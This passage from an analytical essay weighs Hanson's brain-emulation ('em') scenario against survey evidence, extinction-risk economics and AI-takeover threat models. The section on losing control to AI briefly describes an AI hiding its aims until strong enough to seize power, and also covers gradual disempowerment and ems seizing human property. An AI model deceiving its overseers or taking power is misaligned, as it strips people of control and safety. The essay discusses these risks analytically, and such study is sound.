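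Some other predictors of approval are odd. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, examined sexual disgust, concern for purity and familiarity with science fiction. People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters tend to disapprove of uploading, while science fiction fans tend to approve. Older people condemn it more than younger people do, according to a passage quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says the team has repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and has no idea why it exists. These attitudes could change a lot as uploading becomes a more familiar idea, so they are a weak guide to how people would feel once it existed.

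Laakasuo (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, reports that Machiavellian people, who are willing to manipulate others for their own benefit, approve of uploading more than others do. But participants judged a scientist's choice to upload, which is different from volunteering, and in Hanson's scenario employers decide whom to copy. The finding therefore may not predict who would become ems. If it did, it would be bad news for anyone who judges the em world by how warm its inhabitants are.

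The story also leaves out most of what people dislike about the em world. The researchers had the scientist's body die so that participants would not think about two copies of the same mind. A person could approve of his choice and still be appalled by an economy in which billions of copies work for subsistence pay.

In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis analyse nationally representative American surveys from 2021 and 2023 that asked people to forecast what a world with widespread sentient AI would be like. These are forecasts, not preferences, so someone who expects digital minds to become very common may dread that outcome.

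### Whether the em would be you

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a 2025 survey of people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 people invited, 22 answered. Sixteen of them (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal emulation would be a real revival, five leaned against, and one was unsure. On average, respondents gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved in 2025 or earlier, assuming the preserved bodies survived long enough.

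These respondents have built careers on the hope of revival, and several of the report's authors run or work for organisations that preserve people. Other groups are less convinced. The report cites a survey of cryonicists, people interested in having their bodies frozen after death, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. It also cites a newer survey of philosophers than the one Shulman used. Asked about the machine that rebuilds a person elsewhere, 40% said the person dies and 35% said the person survives. In the earlier survey, survival was the more common answer.

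Believing that an em would be you is also not a reason to want the em world. The report points out that this belief makes it more frightening to imagine the em running on a computer controlled by someone who may not care about your interests.

### What neuroscientists think is possible

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, which is encouraging for emulation. But respondents disagreed about how much detail a scan would have to capture. Only 46% agreed that scientists could in principle read even one specific memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure, and 32% disagreed.

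The survey then asked about an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, first with chemicals and then by cooling. If scientists had a detailed map of that brain but had recorded brain activity only from other members of the species, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that they could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's memories. The median estimate rose to 62% if they had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells. Until such recordings are possible in humans, the lower figure applies to copying a particular person.

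Surveyed experts were divided on whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. The median probability estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents neither group well. Resolving the disagreement will require experiments.

The median neuroscientist gave a 50% chance of an emulated roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. That is much later than Schons's optimistic guess of the late 2040s. Most of these neuroscientists do not work on emulation, and they answered before the AI progress of the past two years, so their dates may be too late. Fewer than 8% of those invited took part, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented.

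### When conscious computers might arrive

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the most detailed survey about the welfare of digital minds. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. For this survey, a digital mind had to be capable of conscious experience and of benefiting or suffering at least roughly as much as a typical human.

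The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median estimate was 20% for creation by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many respondents lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might come first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked larger groups of AI researchers and the American public a similar question, and the median answer in both groups was also 50% by 2050.

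The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of consciousness, with a median estimate of 88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems such as today's AI. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine learning.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. This could matter a lot, because the answers for 2040 varied widely between groups. The median was about 50% among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the forecasters. There were just seven forecasters, but they had the least professional interest in the subject. Caviola and Saad also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind favoured functionalism about consciousness.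 Some of the others may still think ems could be conscious, but the 88% figure should not be taken as the view of philosophers in general.

### How quickly their numbers could grow

Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take before all digital minds together could benefit or suffer as much as a given number of humans.

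| Equivalent number of humans | Median answer | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

Going from a thousand to a trillion in nine years means doubling about every 3.6 months. That is slower than Hanson's forecast for the em economy, but about as fast as the quickest supply-chain estimates for automated factories. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few people expected growth to take centuries.

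Respondents who expected rapid growth pointed out that digital minds are easy to copy, and that anyone with enough chips to train one could run many. On one estimate, a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, so a trillion minds would need 10^27, about 100,000 times the estimate of today's AI hardware that Restrepo's critics used. If hardware and software improvements together increased effective computing power tenfold every year, closing the gap would take five years. But the growth figures behind this argument are for the computing power used to train AI systems, and the world's total supply of chips may not grow as fast.

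In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller bases these estimates on possible uses of AI and trends in chip production. To avoid the question of consciousness, Shiller counts systems with visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. In the mid-range estimates, most of these systems would be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games.

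Hardly any of these digital minds would be ems, which djbinder estimates need far more hardware. Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does, but for ems, hardware would be the first limit. Both sets of forecasts therefore support the idea of a huge digital population, but give little reason to think it will consist of ems.

### Whether digital minds would have good lives

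Caviola and Saad also asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 67 respondents, 52 answered. Their answers leaned slightly positive, with a median of 5.0 and an average of 4.4. About 20% expected combined welfare to be negative.

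These answers are sometimes the closest thing we have to expert opinion on whether ems would be glad to live, but respondents were again asked to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system. Their reasons are more useful than their scores because we can check which reasons would also apply to ems.

Several reasons for optimism about digital minds would not apply to ems. Some respondents expected designers to build digital minds that feel happiness and avoid suffering, or to train them so that doing a task well feels good. Others thought digital minds would change themselves to escape bad experiences. These reasons all depend on understanding and redesigning minds, which Hanson assumes people could do only in limited ways with ems. The claim that happier minds would be more productive does apply to ems, and the experiments on mood and output give it some support.

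Most of the reasons for pessimism apply at least as strongly to ems. Owners might treat digital minds as tools, the law might not protect them, and they might spend their lives on dull work they could not refuse. The fear of suffering during training applies less because an em would already be trained, although faulty early emulations could suffer instead. Someone who accepted all the respondents' reasons should therefore probably be less hopeful about ems than about the AI systems in the question.

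People may find it easier to sympathise with ems than with other digital minds, because ems would remember being human. Respondents expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit. They thought moderate support for basic protections from harm might develop within ten years of the first digital mind, but that support for full civil rights would stay limited.

Caviola and Saad also asked whether it would be good to ban the creation of digital minds until 2040. Opinion was mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted more time to prepare, while opponents worried that a ban would delay digital minds until more was at stake.

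## Compared with human extinction

In June 2016, Bryan Caplan asked Robin Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it was, the age of em as Hanson described it, and an age of em that ended in human extinction within one calendar year. Hanson replied under the questions on Econlib (2016), rating them 2, 5 and 4.9.

Hanson reinterpreted Caplan's first question as being about the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to a future in which humanity continues without ems or any other AI until it dies out naturally, and a 5 to one in which it reaches the em stage and then has a decent chance of going further. He could therefore think em life was mediocre and still give a 5 because of what might follow.

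Caplan, appalled, replied on Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand how Hanson reconciled that horror with a loss of a tenth of a point.

Hanson answered in the comments that a tenth of a point is a "HUGE harm" if the whole future is hugely valuable. If each point stands for ten trillion good lives, for example, a tenth of a point is a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. This fairly answers the charge that he doesn't care, but he still rates an em era that kills every biological human far above a long human future without AI.

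### What the two economists disagree about

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and if he is right, no number of them could make up for losing humanity. Hanson calls it "bizarrely numerological" to give moral value only to creatures made of certain atoms. His objection applies to people who think ems would have feelings but still wouldn't matter morally, not to those who think ems would have no feelings.

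Hanson and Caplan also mean different things by "descendants". Hanson uses the word for ems in his book, while Caplan writes on Econlib (2016) that it means biological humans to him and, he believes, to almost everyone. A reader named Jared suggested a good test, which is to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged and with a cheap robot body. Our species would be extinct, but if these really were the same people, it is hard to say who would have lost anything important. Someone who still found this terrible would have to value human biology for its own sake.

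Someone who accepted ems as conscious and as descendants could still side with Caplan, because most people don't think creating one person makes up for killing another. Hanson adds up value over the whole future, in which eight billion people are a small number, while Caplan is thinking about the people he knows. This seems the deepest of the three disagreements, because proving that ems were conscious wouldn't settle it, though Caplan never says what he would think if he stopped doubting em consciousness.

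### Extinction with and without successors

Human extinction would normally mean that everyone alive dies and nobody comes after them. If ems survived and had good lives, the deaths would be just as bad, but the loss of future lives would be much smaller. Ems could probably bring the species back by building egg and sperm cells from a stored genome, as another reader, Peter Gerdes, pointed out, but that wouldn't help the people who had died.

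The standard definition of existential risk concerns the second loss. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include ems. Under this definition, biological humans could die out without an existential catastrophe, and one could also happen while every human was still alive. The paper sorts such catastrophes into four kinds and uses "posthuman" to mean a civilisation with far greater abilities than ours.

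| Kind | What happens | A version involving ems |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A war kills all ems and all humans |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One em takes over and stops anyone else from being emulated |
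| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what we value | Competition removes leisure, art and perhaps consciousness |

Hanson's 2, a humanity that never develops AI or ems, closely resembles what Bostrom calls a crunch. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to advance as an existential disaster, even if everyone is comfortable. On this point he is closer to Hanson than to Caplan.

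In Bostrom's shriek, an em makes itself smarter by running faster, adding hardware or streamlining its own mind. It then uses that intelligence to find further improvements, until it is far ahead of everyone else. This requires ems to be easy to redesign, which Hanson assumes they are not, so the competitive em scenario is more likely to end in what Bostrom calls a whimper.

But poverty among ems would not by itself make the em era an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom requires the damage to be permanent. He thinks humanity could recover even from a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, and Hanson's em era lasts a year or two. Bostrom still worries that once free competition between copies has begun, nobody may be able to stop it.

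If the poverty did become permanent, people with different moral views would disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 10 trillion ems each have a welfare of 1. Suppose the same resources could have supported 1 trillion ems with a welfare of 50 each. On the total view, the poor future achieves a fifth of the possible value, which is a great loss but still far better than an empty universe. On the average view, it achieves only 2%, which is surely a drastic loss of potential. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 2, its value is −10 trillion, so extinction with no successors would be better. If the ems felt nothing, anyone who thinks value requires experience would consider the poor future no better than an empty one.

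Bostrom also considers judging the future by how many people alive now get to enjoy it. By that standard, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a catastrophe, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey expected human emulation around 2125, which would be too late for nearly all of us. Bostrom leaves open whether this is the right way to define a desirable future.

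### Would biological humans survive?

Hanson argued in 1994 that ems would be less likely to kill ordinary people if the two groups lived and worked together. He asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They could win if they worked together, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted ems to live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and courts. He warned against banishing ems to space or the seas, owning them as property, or taxing them especially heavily.

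Hanson gave a fuller version of this argument in Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Workers today could agree to rob all retirees, but organising this would take a lot of effort, and the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. One such robbery would make the next easier, so everyone else would have reason to fear being robbed too. A well-integrated group would also hear about the plan early and could fight back or suggest a different victim.

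Ems would have a particularly good reason to respect this argument. Hanson expects old ems to retire to slow, cheap hardware, where they would be about as helpless against fast ems as biological humans would be. A working em who expected to retire would not want a precedent for robbing slower minds.

Friendship would protect humans much less. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a remark that takes a human ten seconds to say would seem to last nearly three hours. Few working ems would have close human friends, or any reason to deal with humans except as shareholders. Caplan stresses on Econlib that humans would own most of the wealth at first while contributing nothing to the economy, which makes them a more tempting target than today's retirees. The temptation would fade as the ems' own wealth grew, because if humans ended up with 0.01% of everything, robbing them would make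 ems only 0.01% richer.

Caplan's best objection is that many generations of ems would pass in one human year. He calculates that if each generation has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in one human year is about 40%. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, ems experience a thousand years in one human year, or 40 generations of 25 years. The risk would then be 18% in the first year and 33% over two years, which is still alarming.

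The 0.5% is invented, but it isn't pessimistic. It amounts to one seizure every 5,000 years on average, and no human legal system has protected anyone's property for that long. Caplan also expects the risk to rise as ems develop an identity of their own. But his calculation assumes that the risk in each generation doesn't depend on what happened in earlier ones. Many ems would live for centuries, and a clan that had profited from secure property for a thousand years might be less likely than a new clan to attack it.

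In *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" of survival, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan asked again on Econlib (2016) whether the calculation was wrong. Hanson had not pointed to an error in it, and it is hard to find one whose correction would make the danger negligible.

Caplan does not fear ems because he expects employers to copy docile people, who would never revolt. This docility would make ems easy to exploit but would also keep humans safe. He even hopes the age of em arrives, though he thinks it astronomically unlikely. Overcoming Bias quotes his further argument that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not either, and ems would start out as slaves. If Caplan is right about the law but Hanson is right that ems would keep ordinary human personalities,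 a vast enslaved population would have strong reason to rebel. This looks more dangerous than what either economist forecasts.

### Losing everything without a war

Ems might not need violence to take what humans own. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that very smart ems would find a way to get all the income, and that biological humans would then go extinct unless ems gave them welfare.

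The article doesn't explain how, but speed alone could be enough. A person who checked their investments once a month would leave a fast em manager unsupervised for 83 years of the manager's time. The manager could overcharge, rewrite contracts or lobby for new taxes long before the owner noticed. Humans could protect themselves by holding a small share of every company and hiring rival ems to watch each other, though the watchers would be as fast as the managers. Humans would also have to outbid em cities for land and energy, as people in Restrepo's zone without AI would.

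Survival of the species is also a very low standard. According to the same article, some humans in Hanson's scenario live on their investments and "everyone else dies out". If a tenth of humanity owned enough to live on and nobody helped the rest, more than seven billion people would die without humans going extinct. That would be among the worst events in history under almost any moral theory, but Caplan's three questions don't cover it.

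Ems could also destroy themselves. The article points out that if they lived only in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them all. It adds that their fast minds might solve problems such as nuclear weapons and global warming before these got out of hand, so the overall effect on risk is unclear.

This gives even Hanson a reason to keep biological humans alive. He expects them to live far from em cities, so they might survive a war that killed every em. If there is a 10% chance that ems wipe themselves out, and humans would survive and rebuild in half of those cases, then intelligent life has a 95% chance of lasting with humans around and a 90% chance without them. If 0 on Hanson's scale meant no future at all, losing humans would lower a 5 to about 4.7, not counting the harm of the deaths themselves.

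### How much risk is fast growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to calculate how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He writes about AI, but the same trade-off applies to any technology that could make people much richer or kill them all.

He starts with the value of a year of life to someone with consumption *c*:

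*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

Being dead scores zero, and the constant *ū* makes living score higher. The number *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*.

To set *ū*, Jones uses the figures that American policymakers put on safety. These imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. If today's average consumption is 1, a year of life today therefore scores 6. The two most important cases then differ greatly as people get richer.

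| Consumption compared with today | Value of a year, *γ* = 1 | Value of a year, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, which would not justify taking much risk.

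In Jones's first model, each year that people run AI, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. He made up both numbers for illustration. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because after that a 1% risk of death outweighs 10% growth. If *γ* is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case.

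### A single gamble, with numbers

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with one gamble at the start. With *γ* at 2 and today's consumption at 1, the value of the future for each person alive today is

value = 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the rate at which later years count for less. Jones sets *r* at 2%, half of it from a death rate of 1% a year.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, so the future is worth 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, it is worth 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 325/341.7, or 95.1%, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%.

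Much faster growth barely changes this. If the economy doubled every year, the highest acceptable risk would be 6.8%. If it doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, it would be 7.1%, about the same as for infinite wealth tomorrow. So for people alive now, the dispute over whether an em economy would double in a year or in weeks hardly matters, at least if *γ* is 2.

Longer lives matter far more than extra wealth. Suppose the new technology also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. Then *r* falls to 1.5%, the future is worth 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. This is because extra wealth loses value as people get richer, while extra years of life keep their value, and extinction is itself a loss of years.

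| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Emulation might extend life much further than this. If it ended death altogether, *r* would fall to 1% and the highest acceptable risk would be 53%. But that applies only if an em of you would be you. Someone who thinks the scan kills them gains no extra life from emulation, so their highest acceptable risk is still about 7%.

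Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a similar view of superintelligent AI. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die of something. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances, and was shocked to see it from someone known for warning about extinction.

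In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

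### What the calculation leaves out

Jones uses the average person's consumption, which hides how the trade-off differs for poorer people. When *γ* is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only two and a half years of their own consumption, compared with six for the average American. Poorer people should therefore be more willing to gamble on growth. But they are also the least likely to own shares, so in an em economy they could lose their wages and get none of the growth.

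The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse and would accept less risk than he calculates.

People can often delay the gamble, too. With *γ* at 2, a year's delay would reduce the value of the future by only about 0.2%, or 0.6% if the technology would also double lifespans, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even one percentage point. People could also spend money to make the technology safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is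 justified in most cases, even allowing for the chance that much of the spending would not work and giving no weight to future generations.

For this scenario, the most important omission from Jones's model is the ems. Its population follows fixed birth and death rates, so the new technology adds no minds. If the choice is between 10 trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each and 10 billion humans with a welfare of 50 each, someone who adds up everyone's welfare should accept up to a 95% chance of total extinction to get the ems. If each em's welfare is −1 instead, the same person should accept no risk.

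Hanson's ratings imply something similar. Extinction with no successors must score between 0, the worst case, and 2, his score for a long human future without AI. If his scores can be averaged like ordinary numbers, he should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of immediate extinction and a 40% chance of reaching the em era to a future that never has AI or ems. Hanson did not draw this conclusion, and he gave the ratings in a quick answer to a blog post, so they may not deserve this much weight.

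## Compared with losing control to AI

If "humans" means people in biological bodies, Hanson's competitive em scenario is itself a loss of human control. Biological humans own shares but make almost no decisions. A typical em would experience four thousand years during a government's four-year term, so voters with ordinary brains could hardly steer an em economy.

If ems count as humans too, the answer is less clear. The Effective Altruism Forum writer bgarfinkel points out that no generation has ever really chosen the long-run future, and mentions *The Age of Em* as a detailed picture of a future that most people today wouldn't endorse. bgarfinkel replaces the vague fear of "losing control of our future" with three narrower ones.

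One fear about losing control to AI is that people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, like the characters in *The Matrix*. An em who can change employers or slow down to save money has some influence, but one whose owner holds its only file has less than almost anyone alive today. Another fear is that people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Ems might be satisfied with theirs, but partly because employers would copy the contented ones. The last fear is that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. The competitive em scenario is almost by definition a missed chance, because it assumes that nobody limits copying.

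None of these fears requires a machine to disobey anyone.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, one system improves itself very quickly, or hides its aims until it is strong enough, and then seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology spreads only if enough of its believers survive to pass it on.

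AI could remove all of these needs. A company that insisted on human managers would lose to rivals that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same might happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson's comfortable shareholders fit relative disempowerment almost exactly, and anyone without shares is at risk of absolute disempowerment.

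| | Competitive em scenario | Sudden AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Fast ems and the largest clans, under competitive pressure | One AI system, or several acting together | AI systems running rival firms and states |
| Whose values persist | Human values at first, then those that win | The AI's | Whatever firms and states reward |
| Is anyone conscious? | Probably, if functionalism is right | Unknown once humans are gone | Humans while they last, and possibly the AIs |
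| Can anyone reverse it? | Perhaps, if ems agree to | Almost certainly not | Early on, but less and less |

An em society would still depend on people in some ways that AI would make unnecessary. Em soldiers could refuse to fire, and em workers could strike. But copying would weaken both protections. A government could staff its whole army with copies of one obedient officer, and an employer could end a strike by restarting copies saved before it began. Ems would also have little power as consumers, because most of their pay would go to hardware and loans.

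Redistribution can make people more dependent on the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, the citizens depend on a government that no longer relies on them. A tax on ems to support biological humans would have the same drawback.

The chance of reversing the outcome depends partly on how quickly it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes changes that people could notice and debate for years, although each step would make resistance harder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment or war might well interrupt it. The em era lasts only a year or two, so a political backlash would have less time to stop it. Ems would have plenty of subjective time to object, but trillions of them would have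 to agree on what to do.

### Ems as successors

If digital minds are going to replace us, ems seem the obvious choice. They would have human memories and affections, so nobody would have to work out how to program human values into a machine. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed also thought ems were more likely to be conscious. This matters because the universe might contain no experience if an AI that felt nothing took over.

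Human values are not always reassuring, though. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that emulations would have our values and that this has its downsides, while showing a picture of marching soldiers. Competition between copies could also remove the gentler values, and engineers could alter the minds that remained.

Ems could also let a few people hold nearly all the power, a danger that has little to do with strange values. Unlike human dictators, copied dictators would not grow old or need helpers who might betray them. Even without a dictator, the ems would be copies of about a thousand people chosen for their productivity, rather than of humanity as a whole.

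A reader commenting on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. The reader expects AIs to be similarly divided. Copies of one person would have much more reason to act together, and copies of one AI system might too, so ems have no clear advantage over AI on this point.

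Preserving today's human values too faithfully may also be a mistake. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for eventually handing decisions to AIs that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought, and that locking in something close to current values would probably miss almost everything a good future could offer. Ems could revise their values as people do, but working ems would have little time for philosophy.

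### When an unaligned AI would make a good successor

Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Paul Christiano asked in 2018 whether an *unaligned* AI could still make good use of the universe. He proposed a demanding test, under which an AI is a good successor if we should give it control rather than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

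If aligned AI scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to score more than 90. Christiano's rough guess was that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to build an aligned one, a score of 25. He thought further reflection could move that guess to 0% or above 90%. If competition left ems with values that scored 60, they would be far better than unaligned AI by Christiano's guess, but still worse than the gamble.

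Christiano argued against people who think of AIs as our children and expect to be pleased with whatever they become. He thought it just as reasonable to compare them with companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxy pursuing some goal descended from profit, and nobody has shown that this would have any value. He also distinguished whether we should treat an AI well from whether we should be happy with what it would do with power, two questions that compassionate people may confuse. The same distinction applies to ems, since an em might deserve every legal protection and still be a terrible ruler.

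Christiano's argument that some unaligned AIs would pass the test starts with the golden rule. In his thought experiment, programmers simulate evolution until a civilisation appears, check that it would treat others decently, and then give it control of the real world. Because it would have evolved much as we did, its values might be about as good as ours. If every civilisation that struggled to align AI did this, decent civilisations would in effect swap worlds, and each would avoid a 10% risk of extinction. Christiano admitted that this was a hopeless way to build AI and called the argument "completely insane". He used it to show that at least some good successors exist.

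Ems seem to fit the argument in one respect, since they resemble us much more closely than simulated aliens would. But the argument concerns a whole civilisation that has passed a test of decency, and Hanson's employers would test ems only for productivity. A broad sample of humanity, scanned and given equal standing, would fit the argument better than a thousand clans of highly productive workers.

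*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later forum post, answers that people rate unaligned AI so low because they picture a stereotype, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Its evidence includes the writer's own Twitter poll. A poll can suggest why people hold this view, but it isn't evidence of what AIs will want. Still, an AI trained on human writing may well have preferences that are far from random. If such an AI's values scored 70 and competition had worn the ems' values down to 60, the ems would be the worse successors.

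Christiano himself concluded that we should build aligned AI if we can. Aligned AI leaves people free to think for longer and hand over power later, or never. Handing power to an unaligned mind, however promising, would give up that option.

### Is fear of AI just fear of descendants?

Hanson thinks the comparison exaggerates how different AI is. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argues that our descendants were never going to be aligned with us. Human cultures vary enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values we dislike, and that they may arrive while we are still alive and be more powerful than we are.

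He made an earlier version of this argument in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon. He argued that if change speeds up while lifespans stay the same or grow, each generation spends more of its life alongside stronger people whose values it rejects. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the special fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He has seen the same unease in audiences who were vaguely optimistic about the future until he described the age of em in detail.

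Hanson admits that a sudden takeover by one AI would differ in some ways. It would happen much faster, which he finds implausible, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied that a scenario in which all humans die seems importantly different from one in which they don't. Hanson answered that fast cultural change might lead human descendants to kill their elders too. That is possible, but it gives us more reason to worry about human descendants and doesn't make AI any safer.

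Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as we do, because companies will design them for jobs that humans used to do, and he expects laws to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith disputes both claims. He argues that an AI can fit into an office without sharing its colleagues' values, and that laws may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the physical power. His objection about values applies much less to ems, whose values would come from a human brain, but his objection about laws applies to them fully.

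Carlsmith then grants, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until we would be horrified by them, even after careful thought. This would seem to give anyone who cares about the future a reason to want more influence over later values. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. But any mind is glad that it got its own values, even one that wants to fill the world with suffering. Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask what the Greeks would say after reflection. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and he would then have been glad that later people abolished it. Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed.

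Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what later people will value, but he distinguishes influencing who comes to exist from brainwashing someone who already exists.

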